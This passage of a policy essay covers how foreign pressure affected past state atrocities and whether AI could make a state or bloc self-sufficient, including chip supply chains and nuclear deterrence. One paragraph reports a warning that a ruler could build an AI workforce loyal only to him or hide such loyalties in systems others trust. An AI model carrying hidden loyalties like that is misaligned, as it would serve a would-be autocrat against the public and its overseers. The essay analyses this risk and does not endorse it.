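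The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland, not for the purges. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons or veto in the 1930s, so these cannot explain why foreigners did so little about the purges. Because foreigners mostly did not try to stop them, the case cannot show whether serious pressure would have worked.

### Tiananmen and China's trade status

On the night of 3 June 1989, Chinese troops shot their way into central Beijing to end weeks of protests. The government admitted to about 200 civilian deaths, while other estimates range from several hundred to more than two thousand. Much of the world learned of the massacre within hours because foreign television crews had come to cover a visit by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

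After the Chinese army shot protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States and the European Community stopped selling China weapons, Japan froze a large package of loans, and the World Bank suspended new lending. A month after the shootings, President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing to assure China's leaders that he wanted to preserve the relationship. Japan's loans and most of the World Bank's lending resumed within two years.

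Washington kept one strong threat, the loss of China's normal trade status, which American law required the president to renew every year. Without renewal, Chinese goods would have faced much higher tariffs. In the first half of 1990, as that year's decision approached, China announced the release of 881 detainees and let the dissident physicist Fang Lizhi leave the American embassy, where he had taken refuge. These steps helped the people concerned, though China went on imprisoning others.

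In May 1993 President Clinton announced that renewal of China's most-favored-nation trade status the next year would depend on "overall significant progress" in human rights. China seemed to have far more to lose. By American figures, its exports to the United States were about 7 percent of its economy, while American exports to China were little more than 0.1 percent of the American economy. Yet in May 1994 Clinton said that China had not made the progress he had asked for, renewed its status anyway and separated trade from human rights. He did ban imports of Chinese guns and ammunition.

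The likely losses were small for the United States as a whole but large for Boeing, grain farmers and other exporters, who lobbied hard. Japan and Europe had not made a similar threat, so their firms stood to take over the lost business. China's leaders also had a stronger reason to hold out, since they believed they could lose power if they tolerated organised opposition. A country can therefore hold an economic advantage over a great power and still lose the dispute if its threat is unpopular at home.

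### Chechnya

Russia fought two wars against separatists in Chechnya, the first from 1994 to 1996 and the second starting in 1999. The wars killed tens of thousands of civilians in a republic of about a million people. Many died in indiscriminate bombing and shelling, but Russian forces also murdered prisoners and villagers. In February 2000 they shot at least 60 people in Novye Aldi, on the edge of Grozny, the capital.

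Journalists filmed the destruction of Grozny in the first Chechen war, so Western governments could not claim they did not know about it. But they wanted President Boris Yeltsin to beat the Communists in the 1996 election. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, admitted Russia that February, during the war, and in March the International Monetary Fund approved a loan of about $10 billion. Yeltsin's need for soldiers and votes restrained him more than foreigners did. Russia withdrew from Chechnya later that year because rebels had recaptured Grozny and the war was unpopular with Russians, whose conscript sons were dying in it.

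In December 1999 the Russian army told everyone in Grozny to leave within days or be destroyed. After protests from abroad, Russian officials said the threat applied only to fighters, and they extended the deadline. The extension may have given some civilians time to escape, but the bombardment continued. When Clinton criticised the war, Yeltsin replied from Beijing that Clinton had apparently forgotten Russia had a full nuclear arsenal.

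In 2000 the UN Commission on Human Rights condemned Russia's conduct in Chechnya by 25 votes to 7, its first such resolution against a permanent member of the Security Council. A similar draft failed by one vote in 2002, after Russia had become an American partner against terrorism. The European Court of Human Rights later held Russia responsible for killings and disappearances in more than 200 cases. Russia usually paid the compensation but almost never punished the killers.

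### What China did in Xinjiang

In April 2017, authorities in Xinjiang began sending large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities to closed camps. OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office, examined official documents, leaked files and satellite images, and interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge. None of the former detainees among them had been free to leave. The reasons for detention recorded in a leaked list of 311 detainees from one district included wearing a veil, having too many children and applying for a passport.

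OHCHR concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It also found the allegations of torture credible and saw signs of forced labour. According to the UN findings reported in South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*, the birth rate in Xinjiang fell by 48.7 percent between 2017 and 2019 while sterilisations rose sharply. Preventing births can be genocide under the 1948 convention if the aim is to destroy a group. The American government describes China's actions in Xinjiang as genocide, but OHCHR did not use the term.

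The main charges over Xinjiang concern detention, forced labour and the prevention of births, and there is no good evidence of mass shootings. How many people died in custody is unknown. In 2021 Chinese officials said they had traced 10,708 people named in a database of victims that exiles use, and that 238 of them had died of "diseases and other causes", but did not say who had died or where.

The Chinese government says it was fighting terrorism, and it counts thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and 2016 and none since. It describes the camps as schools that taught Chinese, law and job skills to people drawn to extremism, and says they could leave whenever they liked. It attributes the fall in births to later marriage and even-handed enforcement of family planning rules. Terrorists did attack civilians in 2014, killing 31 people at a railway station in Kunming and 39 at a market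 in Urumqi. Such attacks could justify arresting the people who plan them, but not locking people up for having beards or applying for passports.

### The UN vote and the American import ban

In October 2022 Western governments asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate the UN report on Xinjiang, but not to condemn anyone. Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022) reports that the council refused by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions, and that this was only the second defeat for a motion there in 16 years. Ukraine later expressed its support, according to Human Rights Watch (2022), but its vote would still have left the motion one short of a tie.

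FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human rights violations* (2022) lists the 19 countries that voted against debating Xinjiang. Nine of them have Muslim majorities, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Qatar and Kazakhstan. China had lobbied for their votes, according to DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022). Some probably also wanted to avoid setting a precedent for debates about themselves. The same month, 50 countries condemned China's treatment of the Uyghurs in a joint statement, and more than 60 backed China in another.

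In March 2021 the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada sanctioned officials in Xinjiang. China retaliated by sanctioning members of the European Parliament, and the Parliament then froze work on an investment agreement with China that the EU had spent seven years negotiating.

The American import ban is the strongest economic measure so far. Congress passed it almost unanimously in December 2021, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*. Since June 2022, American customs officers have presumed that any product made even partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. They apply the same presumption to goods from companies elsewhere in China that are on the act's entity list.

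By mid-2026 American customs officers had turned away more than 24,300 shipments, worth about $1 billion, under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, according to Shapiro's *UFLPA Entity List Expands by 43 Companies in Largest Update to Date*. That is about $250 million a year, compared with about $440 billion in American imports from China in 2024. The $1 billion total leaves out goods that importers no longer order, which may well be worth more than those stopped at the border.

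The ban hurts the government responsible much less than it hurts some exporters. When it took effect, Ji noted in *US-China relations* that Xinjiang did not depend on exports and that transfers from Beijing cushioned its economy. Exporters can also sell elsewhere. CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (2025) points out that American customs lets importers send refused goods on to other countries, and that Chinese statistics show Xinjiang's exports rising. Jamestown Foundation's *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* warns that Chinese digital trade platforms give American importers and officials little information about where materials come from.

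The United States has recently tightened the ban. *US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026) reports that the Trump administration made its first additions to the list of companies in July 2026, raising the total from 144 to 187. China then blacklisted six American companies (Lawler, *China responds to expanded UFLPA Entity List*, 2026). In October the United States added three genetics companies that it accuses of helping to run mass surveillance in Xinjiang, bringing the total to 190 (Newsroom America, *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor*, 2026).

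Most other pressure has weakened. Amnesty International's *China* (2025) found that China had ignored the UN report's recommendations, and Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the UN human rights office has given no substantive public update on Xinjiang since 2022. Two campaigners for Uyghur rights write in ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026) that governments have quietly put economic and strategic interests first. Campaigners usually want governments to do more, but China's confidence supports their account. According to Xinhua's *China condemns tariff abuses under pretext of "forced labour"* (2026), China spoke at the Human Rights Council in June 2026 on behalf of nearly 20 countries against tariffs imposed in the name of stopping forced labour.

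### Whether pressure closed the camps

Chinese policy changed after the camps became known abroad. On 24 November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published secret instructions for running the camps, and on 3 December the US House of Representatives passed a sanctions bill. On 9 December the head of Xinjiang's government announced that all the "trainees" had graduated. Many camps closed, and some detainees went home. Švec, a scholar whose research ICIJ describes, argues that leaks and sanctions pushed Beijing into this. ICIJ has an interest in showing that its leak mattered, but the timing fits Švec's argument.

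The retreat seems to have begun before the leak, however. In August 2019, three months earlier, an official Chinese paper said that most trainees had already graduated. The leak may have hastened the end of the camps or prompted the announcement, but it cannot have started the retreat. Foreign criticism before August might have, since a UN committee had expressed alarm about the detentions in August 2018.

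The online magazine Domino Theory suggests instead that the camps closed because they had served their purpose. By then the government had frightened the population and put it under close surveillance, and it had other places to hold people. Amnesty International's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* cites satellite analysis showing that China built or expanded at least 61 detention sites in Xinjiang between July 2019 and July 2020.

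Prosecution figures also suggest that China did not use prisons simply in response to foreign pressure. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that prosecutors in Xinjiang charged 540,826 people between 2017 and early 2022, and that Chinese courts would have convicted almost all of them. Two-fifths of those prosecutions came in 2017, before most foreigners had heard of the camps. The total includes ordinary crimes, but it equals about 2 percent of the region's population.

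Pressure probably affected the form of repression. A specialist interviewed by ICIJ thought it had helped speed up the move from mass internment to other kinds of control, which were in some ways better. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies the region, told The Irish Times that the leaks had prompted the official statements, but that most of the "graduates" were still confined or working under coercion. Human Rights Watch reports that hundreds of thousands of people remain in prison. *Four Years After Landmark UN Assessment, Uyghur Forced Labour Persists* (2026), published by the End Uyghur Forced Labour campaign coalition, reports that forced labour has intensified.

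The best evidence that pressure freed people concerns ethnic Kazakhs. Many had relatives in Kazakhstan who campaigned for them. In Amnesty International's *The process of being released from an internment camp*, one former detainee recalls that nearly all the Kazakhs in his camp were let out, and many believe public pressure was the reason. China could release them without changing its policy towards the Uyghurs, and it wanted good relations with Kazakhstan, which later voted against the UN debate.

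### Jewish emigration and the Jackson–Vanik amendment

The Soviet Union made larger concessions in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was a nuclear superpower with a veto in the UN Security Council. It rarely let citizens emigrate, and in August 1972 it began charging educated emigrants a heavy tax, supposedly to repay the cost of their schooling. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed denying normal trade status and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Their amendment became law in January 1975 and was later the basis for the annual decisions on China's trade status.

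These are approximate numbers of Jews who left the Soviet Union:

| Year | Emigrants | Relations with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13,000 | Improving |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Trade deal signed, amendment before Congress |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Amendment in force, Moscow rejects the trade deal |
| 1979 | 51,000 | Arms treaty signed, Moscow still hoping for better trade terms |
| 1984 | 900 | Very poor since the invasion of Afghanistan |
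| 1989 | 71,000 | Cold War ending |

Moscow stopped collecting its exit tax on educated emigrants in 1973, while Congress was still considering the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which tied trade benefits to freedom of emigration. Emigration fell after the amendment became law. Another new law had reduced the reward for cooperating by capping American credits at a level Moscow found insulting. The threat seems to have worked best while Moscow could still hope to gain something by giving way. But emigration also rose and fell with the general state of US-Soviet relations, so the amendment may deserve less credit than the wider bargaining over weapons and trade.

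Emigration is a modest demand because it lets a government get rid of discontented people without sharing power. It can still save lives if killing comes later. West Germany paid Romania to let more than 200,000 ethnic Germans leave between 1967 and 1989. A ruler who did not need his subjects' labour would lose even less by letting them go, if other countries would take them. For Uyghurs, both permission to leave and refuge abroad are in doubt. China restricts their travel abroad, and Thailand sent 40 of them back in February 2025, although Canada has promised to resettle 10,000 Uyghur refugees.

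### The Helsinki accords and what Moscow wanted

Since 1954, Soviet leaders had wanted an international conference to confirm Europe's post-war borders. They got most of what they wanted in Helsinki in August 1975, when 35 governments signed an agreement that declared those borders inviolable. In return, the Soviets made promises about human rights and contact between families, which they expected to ignore.

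Dissidents in the Soviet bloc used their governments' promises in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act against them. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded a group in Moscow to report violations, and similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania and elsewhere. In Czechoslovakia, Charter 77 cited the agreement when it demanded that the government obey its own laws. Information from these groups reached the regular conferences that reviewed the agreement, where Western diplomats could raise individual cases.

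The immediate result was more arrests. Orlov received seven years in a labour camp, and by 1982 so few members of the Moscow group were free that it disbanded. The political scientist Daniel Thomas nevertheless argues that Helsinki helped end communist rule by giving scattered opponents a common cause and foreign allies. That seems right about the opposition in Czechoslovakia, but it explains less about Poland, where strikes over food prices set off the largest opposition movement, and it cannot explain why Gorbachev chose not to send in tanks in 1989.

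By the late 1980s Moscow wanted a lot from the West. It was importing tens of millions of tonnes of grain a year, the price of oil had collapsed in 1986, and Gorbachev needed arms cuts and foreign credit to save his reforms. He also wanted to host a human rights conference in Moscow. The United States and Britain withheld their agreement until January 1989, by which time the Soviet government had released most of its known political prisoners, allowed far more emigration and stopped jamming foreign radio stations. Gorbachev had his own reasons for these changes, but he could also cite the Western conditions when arguing with colleagues who opposed them.

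The Soviet government of those years was no longer carrying out mass killings at home, so none of these concessions ended one. It held thousands of political prisoners, and releasing them did not seem to endanger its rule. China sells far more to the West than the Soviet Union did, so in principle it has more to gain from a bargain. But it can hurt the West far more in return, and no Western government has publicly offered it better terms of trade for releasing the Uyghurs in its prisons.

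## Whether AI could make a state or bloc economically self-sufficient

The Soviet government made concessions in the late 1980s partly because it needed the West's help. A government that wanted nothing from abroad would have had little reason to bargain. AI might eventually make a country self-sufficient, but it could end a ruler's dependence on his own subjects much sooner.

A ruler stops needing his subjects when machines do their work, wherever the machines come from. An oil state could replace its people's work with robots, drones and computer chips bought abroad, but it would then depend on foreign suppliers more than ever. To do without foreigners as well, a country would have to make the machines, build the factories that make them and produce all the materials they need.

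A state or bloc could be self-sufficient without making the best products in the world, as long as its ruler accepted the resulting hardship. North Korea's rulers have accepted a great deal of it. Chips several years out of date might be good enough to run surveillance cameras and armed drones, so a government could become hard to pressure long before its industry caught up with the world's most advanced producers.

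Cutting off a government's supply of foreign chips would also reduce its computing power only gradually, because it would keep the chips it already owned until they failed. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year, 59 percent would still be working after five years. A government that rents computing power from a foreign company can lose it within hours.

### How one economy could outgrow the others

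Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might come to produce almost all the world's output without attacking anyone. This could give it what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. A country with an economy that large could probably also afford to build any industry it lacked.

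Today a country can turn its output into more factories, but not quickly into more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, including physical work, it could do both. Robots would build factories that made more robots, and a larger economy could also pay for more research. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

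Here Y0 is the size of the economy at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k at 0.01, two economies that start at 1 and 0.5 develop like this:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
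| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 2 to 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 0.67 | 0.67% | 3 to 1 |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.91% | 11 to 1 |

If both had grown at the same steady rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2 to 1.

The smaller economy is always 100 years behind the larger one, but the gap in size widens because the larger economy grows more and more in each of those years. Davidson gives a more realistic example, in which one country's output is 50 percent larger than another's. At 3 percent growth, that is a lead of about 14 years. If output began doubling every two years, the same 14-year lead would be seven doublings, and the larger economy would be 128 times the size of the smaller one.

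The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so the formula can hold only for a time. Davidson accepts that growth would eventually reach physical limits and that other countries could then catch up. The leader might prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But other countries would be claiming them too, and Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of these resources.

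### Why a leader would need more than half of world output

The formula treats each country as if it were alone. Countries that trade with each other grow more as a single economy would, so a leading country's rivals could combine against it. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while everyone else formed one bloc, its share would fall from 25 to 10 percent after 100 years under the same formula, with world output starting at 1.

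Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world, and thinks AI could lift the United States or China above that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. A similar eightfold gain relative to the rest of the world would raise the United States' share to about 73 percent and China's to about two-thirds.

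The comparison with Britain is weak support. Britain took four centuries to reach 8 percent and never came near half. Other countries also copied its machines, and by 1913 the United States and Germany had larger economies.

An alliance would start much closer to half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce just over 50 percent at market exchange rates, but well below half after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

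Members of such an alliance would also have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. Partners who foresaw this might prefer that no group tried to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could still hold a bloc together.

### What it would cost to stop trading

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a United States that produces more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading, causing output to fall by two-thirds everywhere. The United States would still produce more than half of world output, and could go on to outgrow other countries.

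A government would be more likely to accept such a loss if it expected to recover quickly. At 3 percent growth, an economy that had lost two-thirds of its output would need about 37 years to regain it. If output doubled every year, the economy would need about 19 months. Davidson thinks a leader would more likely separate gradually, or threaten to separate in order to get better terms of trade.

Davidson's example assumes that everyone suffers equally. Suppose instead that the leader has 60 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of its production because it can't get one essential machine, while the rest of the world loses only a third. The leader's share drops to 43 percent, and the leader can no longer outgrow the others. A large economy can therefore be vulnerable if smaller ones make the things that are hardest to replace.

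### How fast technology would spread

Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy, buy or steal technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China each grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technologies. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

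To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales. Most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by working with foreign manufacturers. In Davidson's example, German workers use American AI to learn how to build better robots with the machines they already have. The robots and the factories that build the next generation are then in Germany.

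Current American policy also encourages technology to spread. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a White House paper by the president's economists, describes a plan to establish "global dominance through technology exports". Exports can make other countries dependent on American products, but they also show those countries what to copy.

Davidson tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. The most likely candidate is an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries, and the export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction. Another is a small group that had seized power in a coup and used obedient AI to run the government and the economy. Such a group would have little need for its subjects, and it could block sales that a democratic government would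 find hard to forbid.

Some critics expect much less diffusion than Davidson does. If the leader's AI made technology advance 100 times as fast as usual, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Engineers elsewhere might need months to copy a product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spies would also find fewer people to recruit, because AI would be doing the secret research.

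Davidson replies that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as inventing. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the leader could keep others from using AI nearly as good as its own. In 2026 it cannot, because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are only months behind the best American ones. But that gap would matter far more if progress became much faster, and leading companies do not release all their strongest models.

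### Whether growth will speed up

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. That estimate relied on studies of what AI could do at the time, and AI has improved a great deal since.

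A more lasting objection is that machines can't do all work. If AI did four-fifths of all work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, output per person could rise at most fivefold. It would then stop rising until machines took over more of the remaining fifth. Growth that keeps speeding up, as in Davidson's formula, requires machines that can do almost everything.

AI is getting closer to making a state or bloc self-sufficient in software and research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would take. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in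 November that progress was still fast. Models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

METR also examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

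These findings persuaded Davidson that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he calls a resulting explosion in AI progress "far from inevitable", partly because researchers may run short of computing power for experiments. More computing power requires more chips, and the United States imports most of its advanced chips.

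So far AI has changed the wider economy very little. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent. By the third quarter of 2026 this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but Furman assumes that three-quarters of the extra money, and nearly 90 percent of the part spent on computers, went on imports. He calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find that AI has had a small effect on overall productivity.

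Furman's 0.3 percent is not strong evidence against faster growth later, because it leaves out any gains in productivity, and railways and electricity also took years to bring economic gains. It is better evidence of how much the American lead in AI relies on foreign factories. According to the Cato Institute, President Trump exempted most AI hardware when he raised tariffs in 2025, which suggests that the US government recognises this reliance.

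### Who makes what in 2026

Several countries that are not leaders in AI make parts of the supply chain that the leaders can't yet replace:

| Input | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| The most advanced chips | TSMC, in Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, the only maker |
| Fast memory chips for AI | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, an American company |
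| Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to pattern chips | Japan, about 90% |
| Refined rare earths | China, more than 90% |

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with light. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of older machines, so it can print much finer patterns. ASML also depends on other countries, since it gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and makes its light source in California. Making the light source in California helps the US government influence where the machines go.

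Memory chips have become so scarce that researchers at the Federal Reserve (2026) track South Korea's export prices for them as a sign of demand for AI. Less obvious materials can also become a problem. Chipmakers use helium, much of which comes from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz, and the 2026 war with Iran disrupted that route.

The United States has tried to bring chipmaking home. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories and other facilities in Arizona, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports that the American share of leading-edge production should reach only about 28 percent by 2032. Its analysis concludes that no country can win economically from AI on its own. This is sound for 2026, but it assumes that people will keep rebuilding industries at roughly the present speed.

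### Export controls and China's drive for self-reliance

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine there. Chinese companies have got round the chip controls by smuggling and by renting computing power in other countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the US Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that puts more scrutiny on sales to data centres abroad. According to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), the rule adds Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to the countries that need a licence.

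China has answered with controls of its own. The widest of its 2025 rare-earth restrictions covered goods made in other countries with Chinese materials. China suspended these for a year under the truce with Washington, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that exporters still need a licence for each sale of seven other rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in magnets for electric cars and missiles. China has also paused separate restrictions on minerals sold to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The short extensions let China renew the threat of restrictions every few weeks.

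Each government can hurt the other, and this has kept both from imposing the harshest restrictions they could. But each new restriction also gives its target a reason to make the restricted product at home, as arms embargoes do.

China has made progress with older lithography and has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind below EUV (Li 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). It still makes only about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). If China doubled production every year, it would pass 130 in five years.

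EUV is much further off. A Chinese prototype has yet to make a chip, James reports. The start-up Langdao Silex has unveiled an EUV light source and promises to commercialise it within three to five years, but it performs far below what chipmakers need. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. China could do so sooner than they expect if AI speeds up engineering, but the builders would still have to make and test extremely precise parts.

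Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking systems come from China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Even if that is right, the percentage is a poor measure of independence, because a machine that lacks one lens doesn't work, and the parts that a country still imports are usually the hardest to make.

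### Which inputs would stay foreign longest

EUV lithography machines, especially their German mirrors, would probably be the last import the United States could replace. It would also need foreign chips and memory for years, because it could not quickly build enough factories to replace those in Taiwan and South Korea. Rare earths are a more urgent weakness but easier to fix. The United States already mines some in California, and the refining methods are known. American companies mostly stopped refining them because the process is dirty and Chinese refiners are cheaper. The country already produces enough food and energy for itself.

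China would also wait longest for EUV machines, and so for large numbers of the best chips. It can make less advanced chips with DUV machines by printing each layer several times, but this is slower and produces more defective chips. The less advanced chips might be enough for a government that mainly wanted to control its population. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States and has a far larger manufacturing workforce, but it imports about 70 percent of its oil and most of its soybeans. Electric cars, stockpiles and pipelines from Russia reduce the danger of a blockade but don't eliminate it.

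A bloc of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would be much closer to self-sufficiency than either country alone. It already makes the most advanced chips and the machines that print them, so it would mainly lack refined rare earths and a few other minerals that come from China. It could probably build enough refineries within a decade if its governments guaranteed a price that Chinese competitors could not undercut. Taiwan is the weak point, because a Chinese invasion or blockade could cut off most of the bloc's best chips at once.

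A self-sufficient bloc would still contain governments that needed each other. If an American government turned on its people, it would depend on Dutch machines, Taiwanese and South Korean chips and Japanese chemicals. The suppliers would depend on American software, designs and customers, so cutting off the United States would badly hurt them too. An American ruler could escape this dependence by rebuilding those industries at home or by taking control of the countries that have them.

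## Which foreign checks would remain on a self-sufficient, AI-empowered power

No government has yet had both machines that do its subjects' work and an economy that needs nothing from abroad. Predictions of how foreign pressure would affect such a government are conjecture, based on rulers who were independent in only some of these ways and on guesses about technology.

### What self-sufficiency does to each form of pressure

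Sanctions would lose most of their force against a self-sufficient power, though foreign governments could still freeze property that its officials kept abroad. But the power could also sanction its critics, as the United States has done to the International Criminal Court, with less fear of retaliation.

A self-sufficient, AI-empowered power would need no foreign aid, and fast growth would soon make up for any trade it lost. Western ties also helped bring down some autocrats, because exporters and officials deserted them to protect their own interests abroad. AI systems doing those officials' work would have no foreign careers to protect, so they would lack that reason to desert.

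Foreign arms suppliers would have no leverage over a country that made its own weapons, but that country might gain more leverage over the clients it armed. The lack of American parts took years to affect Indonesia's transport planes. A ruler who imported robot soldiers might depend on the manufacturer for software and lose the use of them within hours if the manufacturer withheld it. AI could therefore make it easier for a supplier to stop a client ruler from killing people, but it could also make the supplier itself harder to restrain.

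Foreign condemnation and courts restrain a ruler partly through the people around him. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader could build an AI workforce loyal to him alone, or hide such loyalties in systems that others trusted. Duterte faced arrest only after leaving office, and a ruler with a loyal AI workforce might never have to leave. His engineers might still fear arrest when they travelled, and he might dislike disgrace, but these would be weak restraints.

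Outsiders would probably still learn of large killings, because they can take satellite photographs without the ruler's cooperation. But if machines did the killing, there would be no soldiers to defect or boast about it on TikTok, and a country that dominated space could blind foreign satellites. A ruler whose machines supplied all the food could also kill people by stopping deliveries, which would be hard to recognise from orbit.

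Military force can restrain even a ruler who needs nothing from anyone. Nuclear weapons largely determine whether other countries could use it, or would need it to protect themselves.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would still deter

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An attacker trying to disarm a well-prepared nuclear state would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead almost simultaneously, with a plan it had never tested. Even perfect missile defence would not stop bombs that the other side had smuggled in.

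Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous. They doubted that a president would trust an AI system to have found them all. But they said that a very sudden advance in AI could change the calculation.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that missile defense has been too expensive, and that a large AI lead could change this by the mid-2030s. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. A country that adds 100 missiles for $100 million then forces its rival to spend $1 billion on interceptors. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the rival would need only $10 million. Cheap radar satellites and underwater drones might also find submarines. More precise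 warheads might reduce deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could make leaders more willing to order a strike.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how deterrence weakens as an attacker grows more confident. Leaving out the cost of preparing the attack, a first strike is worthwhile if the prize exceeds

D × (1 − π)/π

Here D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance of disarming the other side completely. If D is 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,000 when π is 50 percent, 111 when it is 90 percent and only about 10 when it is 99 percent.

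Fearon's argument seems stronger when the weaker side has time to respond, because hiding a few warheads is much easier than finding all of them. It would be less convincing if one country made decades of progress in a few years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that building the first of America's new missile submarines will take from 2020 to 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

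But a secure nuclear arsenal protects a country only from foreigners, so it does not help people whose own government wants to kill them. In the worked example, an expected loss of 725 would deter the rulers who lived on rents. If they valued their survival at 15,000, ten times everything their country would ever earn, they would be deterred only if the killing raised their risk of nuclear destruction by nearly five percentage points. A foreign government that made such a threat believable would run much the same risk itself, to protect people who were not its citizens.

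### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

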